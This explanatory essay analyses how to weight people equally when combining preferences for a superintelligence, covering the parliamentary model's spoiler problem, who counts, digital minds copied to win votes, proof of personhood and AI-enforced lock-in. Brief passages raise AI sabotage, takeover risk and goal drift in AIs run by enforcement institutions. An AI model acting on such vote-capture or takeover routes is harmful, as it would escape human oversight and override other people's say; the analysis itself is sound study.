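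A superintelligence would have far more options than that. Cederborg points out that it could build a successor that gives each person's delegate anywhere from 0 to 10²⁰ votes, with each allocation counting as a separate option. If Bob wanted one particular successor and nothing else, the method that better protects people with graded views from people who see everything in black and white would let him control the AI. Range normalisation would stop him, because it caps the value of his favourite at 1.

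### The parliamentary model

Bostrom's parliamentary model, from *Moral uncertainty* (2009), replaces the sum with a negotiation. It addresses what people should do if they don't know which moral theory is correct. They imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and do what the delegates would decide. The delegates negotiate as if a lottery would settle the vote, so that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning, although no lottery takes place. *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) works out the idea in detail.

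Arbital borrows the model for CEV, with delegates representing people instead of theories. Its disagreement point, the random-dictator baseline, gives everyone an equal chance of becoming dictator. In the example, this means a two-thirds chance of X and a one-third chance of Z. A and B can expect about 6.7 each and C about 33, the same as when they split the resources. All three prefer Y to this lottery, so they have good reason to agree on Y.

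The imagined lottery is meant to protect minorities. The 51% who mildly want to hurt everyone else would back down, because otherwise they would face a 49% chance of the minority getting its way. The lottery also gives everyone the same fallback procedure, which the Nash product alone does not. If C could get 80 by walking away from the talks, C would reject both X and Y, even if the formula gave everyone equal bargaining power.

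### The spoiler problem

The same lottery creates the problem that Cederborg found, where a 1% minority that wants to create a hell for everyone else can take all the resources. More generally, let s be the fraction of people who want this, and let hell be h times as bad as heaven is good. If everyone else would use the dictatorship to create heaven, failed talks are worth (1 − s) − s·h to them. If the value of heaven is proportional to the resources spent on it, they would accept any deal that left them at least that fraction of the resources. The spoilers can therefore demand up to s(1 + h) of the total:

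| How many times as bad hell is | Most that 1% of people can demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 50 | 51% |
| 99 | 100% |

A minority that wants to hurt others gets more than the equal share it would get if it only wanted resources for itself, and the worse the harm it wants, the more it gets. This works only if the minority really wants the harm, because the delegates represent people's actual preferences and cannot bluff.

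Beyond the last row, the spoilers can take all the resources and still demand more. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a few fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment. They would give up a small chance of that punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. The heretics' delegates accept the lesser punishment because it is the best they can get under the rules. It could still be horrific, since the only limit is that the AI must be able to think of something much worse.

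A reader suggested showing the problem with some cake and five people, one of them a sadist who likes spanking. If talks fail, each person has a one-fifth chance of becoming dictator. Being spanked is four times as bad as having the cake is good, so the other four each expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 from failed talks, and the sadist can demand all the cake.

Cederborg and Chi write in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* (2024) that the flaw went unnoticed for many years. It matters little in Bostrom's original setting, because few people believe in moral theories whose delegates would want to hurt each other. Among billions of people, though, some will want to hurt others.

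The obvious repairs have their own problems. Removing the lottery would again let a 51% majority do whatever it wants. Another repair is to let delegates vote only for Pareto improvements, changes that benefit someone and harm nobody. Cederborg replies that with billions of people, anything a powerful AI did, including nothing, would make somebody worse off, so no options would be left. Measuring harm against the AI doing nothing would make inaction harmless, but the AI might never be able to do anything else.

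Switching to a range-normalised sum would not fully solve the problem either. Suppose 99 people out of 100 rate heaven at 1, getting nothing at 0 and hell at −100. The difference between heaven and nothing is then only 1/101 of each person's range. The remaining person wants all the resources and rates everything else at 0. Giving this person everything raises their score by 1 and lowers the others' combined score by 99/101, or about 0.98, so the AI does it. This person doesn't want to hurt anyone, and gets everything because the others rate hell so low.

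Cederborg's own proposal limits which preferences count. The AI ignores a preference about Steve unless it counts as concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of including it. The same rule protects everyone else. This would stop the fanatics, because their wish to punish heretics would no longer count, even in the imagined lottery. But someone must decide what counts as concern. A parent may sincerely believe that a daughter will be damned if she leaves their religion, and the fanatics may say that punishment is good for the soul. The rule also goes beyond weighting people equally, since it discards some preferences because of their content.

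### Agreeing on a slogan

"Equal weight" can describe many formulas because preferences have no common unit. In Schelling's $100 game, a dollar is worth a dollar to both players, so only one division is equal. A and B would do best with one vote each, and C would do best with the raw sum. A and C could both appeal to equality in defending the formula they prefer. C could complain that a majority vote lets two people with little at stake overrule one with a great deal at stake, and A could complain that the raw sum gives C ten times as much influence.

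Designers cannot leave an AI to choose the rule for combining people's views. As Baum points out, the AI would already need such a rule to combine people's views about which rule to use.

Yudkowsky's hope that people will agree on a procedure before they see its results is somewhat plausible here, because few people could predict which formula would suit them best, and the compromise, Y, wins under several of them. But a large, united religion could predict quite well that it would benefit from majority voting, and a small group with one overriding demand could predict that it would benefit from variance normalisation. Governments would have experts to do the calculations, and if delegates represented whole countries, they could propose other formulas, such as votes in proportion to the square root of population.

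The most obvious formulas are probably one vote each and equal shares of resources. One vote each lets a bare majority do anything to everyone else, and equal shares can leave everyone worse off than a compromise would. Fixing these faults takes rescaling, an agreed list of options, a carefully chosen disagreement point and perhaps a rule about which preferences to ignore. Each addition may improve the formula, but it also gives the parties more to argue about and makes it less likely that they would all think of the same formula on their own.

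## Who counts as one person

Whichever formula people agree on, someone has to decide whose preferences go into it. Baum separates three choices in designing an AI that follows society's values: standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are), and aggregation (how to combine them). Weights and normalisation belong to aggregation. Standing, like the rule for combining views, has to be settled in advance, because a vote on who counts already needs voters. Baum notes that women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

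The choice of whom to count can affect the result more than the formula for combining their values. Roughly 100 billion people have lived and died, so if the dead counted equally, the 8 billion people alive today would have about 7% of the total weight.

### From small children to all sapient beings

About a quarter of humanity is under 15. Elections exclude children on the grounds that they lack the judgement to vote well. Baum replies that excluding so many people is arguably unfair in itself and could skew the result, since the young often disagree with their elders, though he adds that parents already look after their children's interests. CEV weakens the case for exclusion because it is based on what people would want if they knew more, so ignorance is no reason to leave out children or uncontacted peoples. But it is hard to say what a two-year-old would want with an adult's knowledge,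 and the answer presumably depends on which upbringing the AI models.

Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that it might be nice to include the late physicist Leo Szilard. He says the living can decide to do so, and that Szilard won't be there to object if they don't. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) think it possible that past generations should benefit equally, and very plausible that they should get something, such as more than 1% of humanity's share. The dead could benefit without getting a vote. For example, an AI could carry out some of Szilard's wishes without letting them affect every other decision. The line between the living and the dead is also a little blurred, since on Arbital, cryonics patients (people frozen in the hope of later revival) count as living if anyone could retrieve them.

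Future people would probably outnumber those alive now, since Earth should stay habitable for a few billion years. Baum worries that an AI serving only the present generation would use up resources that later ones need, because people tend to care less about the distant future. But nobody can ask future people what they want, so someone alive would have to speak for them. Who will exist also depends on what the AI does. Baum's example is posthumans, people transformed by technology. They may never exist if only present humans count and prefer to stay as they are, but if posthumans count too, their wish to exist weighs against that preference.

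The case for counting animals is that they can suffer. Baum points out that robots already manage livestock in some places, and that robots that learned their values only from people could continue the abuses of factory farming, or make them worse by replacing farmhands who felt some empathy. Robots that also learned from the livestock might set them free. However, "one individual, one vote" can't extend to every living thing, because bacteria would outnumber all other voters.

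Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals:

1. People may be wrong to think that mammals matter. If mammals do matter, people's extrapolated wishes will reflect that anyway.
2. Extrapolated mammals might want terrible things, such as to rule over other animals and let them suffer.
3. As with any other cause, people who care about animals can spend their own share of influence on them.

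Yudkowsky admits that the first two reasons would equally allow a project's contributors to count only themselves. The contributors, too, might be wrong to think that other people's wishes matter, and those wishes might turn out to be horrible. The argument must therefore rest mostly on the third reason, which depends on mammals being unable to help or oppose the project.

He says much the same about all sapient beings, that is, every thinking creature the AI believes exists in the universe or beyond it. Many of them might have wishes as alien as a parasitic wasp's. He says that "they aren't here to protest" in the meantime, and that humans can include them later if that is a good idea.

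### Caring without counting

People on the list can still protect a being left off it. Arbital predicts that few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for everyone, so a small minority who strongly objected should be able to prevent it. This is plausible if the formula accounts for how strongly people care, but less so under a majority vote. The protection lasts only while enough people on the list want it, so it fails in Yudkowsky's example, where 90% of people would happily hurt artificial persons.

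A being's inability to protest is also not a just reason to exclude it. A pig in a factory farm suffers no less because it cannot withdraw political support. And if the power to cause trouble were grounds for inclusion, an AI that could sabotage the project would qualify. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) say that weighting by bargaining power comes "perilously close" to "might makes right", and that it gives no guidance to people who want to help vulnerable beings regardless of how much power those beings have.

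Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, take their account of a person from the philosopher John Rawls, who required two capacities: a sense of justice, and the ability to form and pursue a conception of the good. They argue that neither requires sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. They don't think current AI systems have both capacities, but they think it likely that future ones will. On their account, such an AI would have valid claims on society whether or not it could make trouble. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an AI called Emma, who has a mind like an adult human's but no vote. Her developer does not even let her form political views, in case they annoy users. They argue that this treatment would wrongfully disenfranchise her.

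Some proposals would avoid the question. Baum cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people should never build machines that would deserve standing. According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, a dozen US states have considered bills since 2022 that would deny AI systems legal personhood in advance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) favours a middle course of giving digital people rights to own property, make contracts and sue, none of which requires having a vote. Even these rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power.

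### The incentive to multiply

If AIs get votes, people can manufacture voters. Suppose 8 billion people have one vote each, and someone creates 9 billion copies of a digital mind that shares its creator's views. If each copy counts as one person, the copies hold 9 billion of the 17 billion votes, or 53%. Normalisation doesn't prevent this, because it gives every copy's preferences the same range as a human's.

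Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital populations could grow this fast. Copying software is quick, and owners can keep adding hardware as long as the copies earn more than it costs. The copies may also need little energy. In one of their illustrations, the energy that sustains one human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, 9 billion copies would need as much energy as 75 million people. Under ordinary democratic principles, the copies would then control taxes, welfare payments and property law.

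The creator of the copies can choose a mind that sincerely supports the cause, so the copies can vote for it without lying or being threatened. In effect the creator gets the extra votes, somewhat as the three-fifths clause of the US Constitution gave slaveholding states extra House seats by counting enslaved people, who could not vote.

A rival could respond with 18 billion copies of its own, which would give it 51% of the votes, the first actor 26% and all of humanity 23%. Every vote would still be equal, but influence would depend on who could afford the most voters, so equal weighting would come close to weighting by wealth. Since each person counts once however simple their mind is, an actor would get the most votes for its money by buying the cheapest minds that qualified. Anyone who foresaw this would have good reason to reject equal weighting from the start unless it came with a remedy.

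Denying all AIs the vote would keep them from outvoting humans, but Baum argues that disenfranchising a group because it would win resembles apartheid in South Africa. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rules people would accept for themselves. If humans could make a baby every few minutes out of garden waste, governments would probably limit births, perhaps by setting quotas or requiring parents to post a bond for each child's upkeep. If humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably stop people from winning elections by buying the most "voting-clones", for instance by making creators share their vote with their copies. Applying the same rules to digital minds would not discriminate against them for being digital.

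A bond covers the cost of looking after the copies, but it won't deter a rich actor who expects to win control of a superintelligence. Quotas limit the number of copies, but someone has to allocate them, and an equal quota for every person requires a list of who counts as a person. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest limiting the political power of copies that someone mass-produced illegally. This removes much of the incentive to make such copies, but it gives them less say because of something their creator did.

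The most ambitious idea in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" is to create a supermajority of digital minds who want to protect humans' position. Every vote could then stay equal, but only because somebody had chosen in advance what most voters would want. The paper also considers giving humans a fixed 0.01% of all resources and leaving the rest to digital minds that get far more well-being from them. With enough wealth, humans might find this over 90% as good as having everything. If humans also had a fixed share of votes, nobody could shrink it by copying digital minds, though digital factions would still have reason to outnumber one another by making copies.

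### Freezing the register

The simplest fix is to count only persons who exist on a certain date, similar to how India divides parliamentary seats using an old census. CEV's rule of extrapolating existing humans already comes close to this. If the date were announced in advance, people would rush to create voters before it. The date should therefore be in the past, ideally before the first digital person existed, so that the actor with 9 billion copies would gain nothing from them.

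A register with a cutoff date would exclude anyone who came into existence later. With about 130 million births a year, a date ten years in the past would leave out more than a billion children. The register could admit new humans and exclude new digital minds, but Shulman and Bostrom's principles rule out giving two otherwise identical beings different moral status because of what they are made of or how they came to exist. Excluding only the digital minds would need some other justification, such as how quickly they multiply.

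Freezing the register seems to work best for a decision made only once, such as choosing a superintelligence's values at launch. Over a century of repeated decisions, nearly everyone on the register would die unless lifespans grew much longer. The survivors could vote to admit others, as men voted to extend the franchise to women, but each admission would reduce their own weight, and they might be able to predict how the newcomers would vote.

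### Splitting one vote among copies

Another repair is for a person and their copies to share one vote. If a digital person makes 99 copies, each of the 100 gets a hundredth of a vote, and the total stays the same. This removes the incentive to make exact copies, as long as people can tell what a copy is.

Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether a copy is a new person or the same person running twice. One vote shared among the copies is right if they are the same person, but if each is a new person, each has only a hundredth of a vote because of a choice they never made. The answer might also change with time, since two copies who have lived apart for twenty years may disagree about everything. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that digital persons could merge with their copies or with other systems, and doubt there is a clear answer to how many persons such a system contains.

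Splitting one vote among a person's copies also creates a new way to steal votes. Someone could steal a copy of a digital person, make 99 duplicates edited to hold the opposite views, and reduce the original to a hundredth of a vote.

An actor could avoid the rule by training new minds from scratch to share its values. Making creators share their vote with everyone they create, copies or not, would close this loophole. But human parents also create people and try to pass on their values, and few people think children should have to share their parents' votes. If a company creates the minds, it is also unclear whose vote they would share.

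### Counting similar entries less

There is no sharp line between a copy and a near-copy, so one could instead discount entries by how similar they are. Researchers call such methods clone-robust. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies the usual way of training a language model on human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm learns a score for each answer. The paper proves that adding near-duplicate answers can substantially change the scores, and that giving less weight to answers that resemble others prevents this. This method would help with the list containing 20 almost identical versions of one plan, but not with duplicate people.

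*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) addresses campaigns that flood a news feed with variations on one message. Its method works with any measure of distance between posts, while that of an earlier paper, *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025), worked only where posts were points in ordinary geometric space. The new method links all posts within a given distance of each other, groups posts that have exactly the same links, gives each group an equal share of the feed, and averages the results over many distances. If a feed has three very different posts and someone adds nine exact copies of one, the other two each keep a third of the feed and the ten identical posts share the remaining third.

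Without such a rule, a campaign that added 900 variants of a message to a feed of 100 posts would fill at least 90% of it. Under the rule, the campaign's share cannot exceed the share that posts near its message already had, plus an amount that depends on how much the variants differ, not how many there are. An attacker can exceed this limit only by writing genuinely different messages.

This would be a poor way to count people, though it is sensible for choosing posts. Similarity alone can't distinguish a manufactured bloc from people who agree, so a billion people who sincerely shared a religion would look like a billion copies, and one eccentric could count as much as all of them together.

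### Proof of personhood

Today it is much easier to fake a person than to create one. Proof of personhood is any check meant to ensure that each account belongs to a real person who has no other account. A voting rule that gave nobody a reason to vote twice would make such checks unnecessary, but *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) shows the drawbacks of such a rule. The paper covers rules under which nobody gains by repeating their vote and nobody loses by voting.

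Suppose Ann has voted, and a second voter with exactly her preferences joins. Because repeating a vote never helps, the result with one such vote must be at least as good for Ann as the result with two. Because voting never hurts, the result with two must be at least as good for the second voter as the result with one. They have the same preferences and are never indifferent between different results, so the two results must be the same. By the same argument, a million voters with the same preferences have no more effect than one. A rule with both properties therefore cannot take account of how many people share the same preferences. A system that does has to check identities or accept that some people will gain by voting twice.

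The checks will make mistakes. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes voting rules that tolerate some fake voters by favouring the status quo. If a fifth of the votes are fake and a change needs more than 60% of all votes, it needs more than half of the genuine votes even when every fake vote supports it. The required majority rises with the share of fake votes. Once more than about a third of the votes are fake, the required majority exceeds the number of genuine votes, so genuine voters cannot bring about change on their own.

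But somebody has to estimate how many voters are fake, and favouring the status quo benefits people who already have more than an equal share. Infants and uncontacted peoples can't prove who they are without help. If the 9 billion digital minds really are persons with one account each, they will all pass the check.

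## What makes a division or a voting rule stable

Even with an agreed formula and a reliable list of who counts, equal weighting needs the consent of people who might do better without it. A party accepts a division if it values its share more than its disagreement point. The value of a share depends on what the party wants.

### One eight-billionth or a 30% chance of everything

Suppose Dana runs an AI project and has a 30% chance of gaining sole control of a superintelligence if she races her rivals. If she loses, she gets nothing. Under an equal division, she gets one eight-billionth of the world's future resources. If having everything is worth 1 to her and having nothing is worth 0, racing is worth 0.3.

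If the value to Dana is proportional to her resources, the equal share is worth 0.000000000125, and racing is worth 2.4 billion times as much. If one eight-billionth of the resources would already give her 99% of what she could want, the equal share is worth 0.99, more than three times as much as racing.

The danger of a race barely changes the first result. Racing would still be worth 0.15 if it destroyed the world half the time. A Dana whose wants grow in line with resources would prefer the equal share only if the world's chance of surviving the race were below about 1 in 2.4 billion. Habryka's hope that people will accept equal weights to avoid a race is therefore much more realistic for people who are easily satisfied.

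Dana can also propose something else, such as 30% of the resources. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues that bargains follow each side's chance of winning a fight, whatever people think of democracy or fairness. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. Each side has a 50% chance of controlling the first powerful AI, so each can expect 50 points out of 100 from fighting. If they agree to remove mostly insects and keep the large animals that the ecologists care about most, each side might get 60, an equal result that depends on the two sides being equally strong.

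Such deals can fail when the parties disagree about their chances. If two rivals value resources in proportion to the amount they get, and each believes they have a 60% chance of winning, no division will satisfy both. Tomasik also describes people with increasing returns, such as someone who wants to build one enormous happy brain and thinks its value grows with the square of its size. Half the resources would give this person only a quarter of the value of having all of them. With a 30% chance of winning, they would accept no less than about 55% of the resources. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

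### Which wants are easily satisfied

Food, shelter and comfort are the clearest examples of wants that a small share could satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, expect most self-interested wants to be like this, and expect altruistic wants to take more resources to satisfy or to have no limit. Someone who wants as many flourishing lives as possible can always use another galaxy, so some of the most idealistic people may be among the least willing to accept an equal share.

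Self-interest can be insatiable too. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people who might want endless copies of themselves, galaxies to collect, or more shrines to their own image. Others might want larger works of art than their rivals have, which no amount of wealth can provide for everyone. Today's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn roughly $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. They may keep some of the rest out of caution or habit, but great wealth has not obviously satisfied their desires for themselves.

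Most people probably have both kinds of wants. Suppose easily satisfied wants make up a fraction a of what Dana cares about, and her satisfaction of the rest grows in line with her resources. The equal share is then worth about 0.99a to her, so she accepts it if a is more than about 0.30. However, a may shrink as she gets richer. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people bargaining now might get most of what they want from goods they soon have enough of, whereas people who are already very rich would be bargaining over unlimited wants. This favours an early agreement, although anyone who can already imagine owning galaxies may bargain like the very rich.

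Groups with different goals can sometimes both get nearly everything they want from a very unequal division of resources. If one group wants an ordinary utopia and another wants as much happiness as possible, the first could take the Milky Way and the second all the other reachable galaxies. Groups with more similar goals can find it harder to agree. Two groups that each want the universe to worship their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

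Moral public goods give Dana little reason to cooperate. If she had the same preferences as the galaxy owners in Forethought's example, a deal to spend everything on civilisations would give her a thousandth of what sole control would, so racing would still be 300 times better for her. The owners gain from cooperating because none of them could have had all the galaxies. The argument for cooperating works for someone who has almost no chance of winning the race, or who wants the shared good nearly as much as anything else.

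### Equal division as a convention

An agreement can also last because everyone expects everyone else to keep to it. In 1993 the economist Peyton Young published a model of how such expectations form. Members of two groups meet in pairs to divide something. Each usually looks at a sample of the other group's past demands and makes the demand that would do best against that sample, but occasionally someone makes a random demand instead. If random demands are rare, one division prevails almost all the time in the long run. This division is the Nash bargaining solution, with more bargaining power for a group that looks at more of the past. If the groups are alike, the division is equal.

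*The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) shows why with a simpler version. Players can demand 30%, 50% or 70% of a pie, and as in Schelling's $100 game, both get nothing if their demands total more than 100%. Suppose everyone demands 50%, and then by chance some start demanding 70%. A player who remembers a fraction h of opponents demanding 70% can expect 50% × (1 − h) of the pie from demanding 50%, or a guaranteed 30% from demanding 30%. Demanding 30% is better only when h exceeds 40%.

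Suppose the convention gives one group 70 and the other 30, and some members of the weaker group start demanding 50. If a fraction m of the demands that a member of the stronger group remembers are for 50, that member can expect 70 × (1 − m) from demanding 70, or a guaranteed 50 from demanding 50. Demanding 50 becomes the better choice once m exceeds about 29%. An unequal convention therefore takes fewer coincidences to overturn than an equal one, and when errors are rare, each extra coincidence required makes the expected wait much longer. In the long run, the society divides equally most of the time.

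But the wait can be extremely long. In simulations by Axtell and colleagues, players who could not tell one another apart sometimes got stuck in a state where some demanded 70, others demanded 30, and the average player got about a quarter of a pie. With 10 players who each remembered 13 past demands and chose at random 10% of the time, reaching the equal split took more than 100,000 rounds on average. With 18 remembered demands, it took about a million. The wait grew exponentially with the number of players, and one simulation with 100 players stayed in that state for more than a billion rounds.

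Axtell and colleagues then gave each player a visible marker, light or dark, unrelated to ability. Players could now remember how each kind of opponent behaved. In one run with 50 players of each kind, after 225 rounds the players divided equally within each group, but dark players demanded 70 from light players, who gave in. Everyone was responding sensibly to experience. In another run, members of the dominant group shared equally with each other, while members of the other group quarrelled among themselves and also lost out to the dominant group. The equal split was still the most likely outcome in the long run, but even with only 10 players of each kind, the players escaped this sort of class system too rarely for systematic study.

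Other versions of the model give somewhat different results. *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split* discusses one in which successful strategies spread through a population, and about 62% of random starting points lead to fair division. Fair division emerges more reliably when players deal with their neighbours. In *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009) replace random errors with deliberate deviations, which people make only in ways that would benefit them if enough others did the same. This can change which division is favoured in the long run. It would not in the three-demand game, because the easiest way out of either convention already involves people asking for more.

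These models give only weak support to equal weighting of persons. Their players bargain thousands of times, while the parties bargaining over a superintelligence might do so only once. Those parties would also have very visible markers, such as nationality or membership of a leading AI project, which would often reflect real differences in power. If even a meaningless marker can sustain a 70–30 division for longer than the simulations run, a marker that reflects power could presumably sustain an unequal division for at least as long.

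### Who can change the weights

A formal rule's stability doesn't depend on expectations alone, because the rule usually includes a procedure for changing it. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, study which voting rules survive when people can vote on the rules themselves. In their model, a rule is the number of votes needed to change the status quo. A rule is self-stable if no other rule could beat it in a vote held under the rule itself.

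Voters in the model don't yet know which proposals they will support, but they know how likely they are to want change. If they are all equally likely to want it, simple majority rule is self-stable, even if that likelihood is very low. In any split, each voter is more likely to be in the larger group, so they all want the larger group to win.

Differences between voters can upset this. Suppose that four of ten voters each have a 1% chance of supporting any given change, and the other six each have a 99% chance. The cautious four would like changes to need eight votes, and the other six would like them to need four. Under simple majority rule, which requires six votes, the six can lower the requirement to four. The cautious four then have enough votes to raise it to eight, and the six can no longer lower it. Barberà and Jackson also give an example with five voters in which every possible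 rule loses to some other rule.

One remedy for an unstable voting rule is a separate, usually stricter, rule for amending it. A constitution that decides ordinary matters by simple majority and requires unanimity to change that rule is always self-stable. But requiring unanimity among 8 billion people would let any one person block any correction, however sensible.

Barberà and Jackson assume that every vote counts the same and leave weighted votes for later work, but self-stability extends easily to weights. Suppose 100 people have equal weights, and 60 of them form a bloc that proposes to cut the other 40 people's weights to zero. The motion passes 60 to 40 under a simple majority rule but fails under a two-thirds rule, which requires 67 votes.

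The two-thirds rule must also be hard to change, or the bloc will change it first. Until 2000, California required two-thirds of voters to approve school bonds, but a simple majority could change that requirement. That year, 53.4% of voters lowered it to 55%. A two-thirds rule also doesn't protect against a bloc large enough to meet it. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, 11 of 16 voters prefer a lower threshold for ordinary decisions, which is just enough votes to meet a two-thirds requirement.

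The bloc of 60 might hesitate to remove the other 40, because any 31 of the 60 could then remove the remaining 29, and 16 of those 31 could do the same again. A member who expects to be removed next has good reason to defend the 40. This gives the 40 some protection, but it fails if the 60 share a religion or nationality that they trust to hold them together.

Strict amendment rules protect unequal weights just as well. Suppose that 40 of the 100 people start with two votes each, for a total of 140 votes. If the other 60 want equality, they need 6 of the 40 to join them under simple majority rule, but 17 under a two-thirds rule. A supermajority requirement would make equal weighting more stable if the parties started with it, but harder to reach otherwise.

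An AI that adds up strengths of preference would treat the bloc's motion differently. If everyone's value grows in proportion to their resources, and the 60 take the 40's equal shares, the gains and losses cancel out. If people are easily satisfied, the 40 lose far more than the 60 gain, so the AI rejects the motion without needing an amendment rule. It could still accept the motion if the 60 strongly wanted to exclude the 40, apart from any resources they gained by it.

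### Weights that follow predictions

Even if nobody amends the weights, people with different beliefs may have good reason to agree in advance that the weights should change. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) looks for Pareto-optimal plans for an AI that acts for several people while learning about the world. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would lead someone to expect to do better without leading someone else to expect to do worse.

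In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. An even split would give each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot with fixed weights can give both an expected 27.

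Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal AI must multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the AI has since observed. Suppose two people start with equal weights, and one gives an event a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2. If the event happens, their weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of 4 to 1. After two such events the ratio is 16 to 1, and after ten it is about a million to 1.

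Both people can agree to this willingly. After the first event, the winner has 80% of the weight and the loser has 20%. Each person sees an 80% chance of being the winner, so each expects to have 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, on average, though they cannot both be right. A sect certain that the world would end next year would gladly trade away all its influence over the years after that, and would have none left when those years came.

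This turns equal weighting into something close to merit weighting, with merit measured by whose beliefs turn out to be right. The parties could forbid this and keep the weights fixed, but each would then expect to do worse. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* describes a similar possibility for ordinary agreements, in which people who bet their wealth on their beliefs gain influence if they turn out to be right.

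Several things limit the drift. If people share the same beliefs, their weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The weights should therefore drift less under CEV than under an AI that uses people's present beliefs, since people who knew more would presumably disagree less about facts. The weights can also drift without changing the outcome. If Alice and Bob had each been only 60% sure of the colour, the bet would have been worth 18 to each of them, and the robot would have split the cake evenly whatever its colour. People also have little reason to gamble a small share if it gives them nearly everything they want.

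Critch and Russell assume that the parties know one another's beliefs and still disagree, and that they don't keep interfering with the AI after creating it. They add that efficient contracts help only if people keep to them after the bets are settled. Someone who had lost ten bets and was left with a millionth of the winner's weight would have a strong reason to back out.

### A rule that enforces itself

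An AI strong enough to hold the loser to the agreement could remove that problem, along with many others that have ended past constitutions. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The paper concludes that an institution run by such systems could probably keep a chosen rule in force for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up the institution.

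Rulers die, invaders arrive, soldiers join coups, and later generations reinterpret old texts. The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would avoid these problems as follows:

1. It stores the rule in digital minds that understand its purpose well enough to judge new cases. Error correction and copies in many places keep the stored minds intact.
2. When a difficult case comes up, it starts fresh copies of the original minds, gives them the facts in different orders, and compares their judgments. It often resets the AIs that do its daily work, in case experience has changed their goals.
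3. AIs do every job the institution depends on, so it does not need the loyalty of human soldiers or officials.
4. It watches for anyone building weapons or a rival power strong enough to threaten it.

If the rule gave everyone equal weight, these measures could stop a 60% bloc from taking the others' weight by force, and the institution could refuse to count a vote to take it. The institution could also, for example, fix people's weights permanently while letting them change their minds about everything else.

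Finnveden and colleagues are more confident that the rule could be stored and the institution defended than that AIs could be made to follow the rule faithfully. They find no convincing objection to complete stability, but they cannot rule out every way an AI's goals might drift. Leaving aside aliens, they think a society that stays stable for a trillion years is more likely than not to be feasible. Tomasik is more doubtful that complex AIs could preserve their goals for billions of years while they keep learning.

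The parties could start with a system that should last a few decades and use that time to make it last longer. MacAskill (2025) calls this shift from short to longer periods of entrenchment "lock-in escape velocity" in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*. A temporary division of influence could thus become permanent without anyone having agreed to permanence.

People who don't trust each other can reach a compromise more easily if they give an AI the power to hold them all to it. But enforcement also makes agreement harder, because nobody can count on correcting a bad deal later. Suppose a country has 10% of the world's power and expects to have 40% in twenty years. It might accept a 10% share in a treaty it could renegotiate, but it would hold out for more in a permanent one. A country in decline would want to sign quickly, and so would most ordinary people if AI is about to take over the work that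 gives them bargaining power.

Permanence alone does not make Dana more willing to share. It prolongs both her equal share and the sole control she might win by racing, so racing remains 2.4 billion times better if her wants have no limit. It may give her another reason to race, because a rival who won could shut her out forever.

The AI also can't enforce anything until it is running. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* notes that the law generally won't enforce contracts over future income, and that some deals would have to rely on AI for arbitration and enforcement. After the parties sign the agreement but before the AI is running, a project that pulls ahead could still decide to keep everything. The parties would need a way to stop it without the AI, such as inspectors in one another's data centres or joint control of the computers.

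## Equal splits in bargaining experiments

An agreement needs less enforcement if the parties are drawn to its terms anyway. Schelling's $100 question suggested that people are strongly drawn to equal shares, but it was informal, and his respondents could not talk to each other. Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-Person Bargaining*, ran a similar test with real money and let the players talk. They had 30 pairs of male students bargain across a table, with ten pairs playing each of three versions of the game.

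In the simplest version, the two students could have a dollar if they agreed how to divide it. All ten pairs took 50 cents each. In another version, one student could take at most 60 cents. A rival to Nash's theory predicted that this student would get only 37.5 cents, because the other could hope for the whole dollar. Again, all ten pairs split the money evenly.

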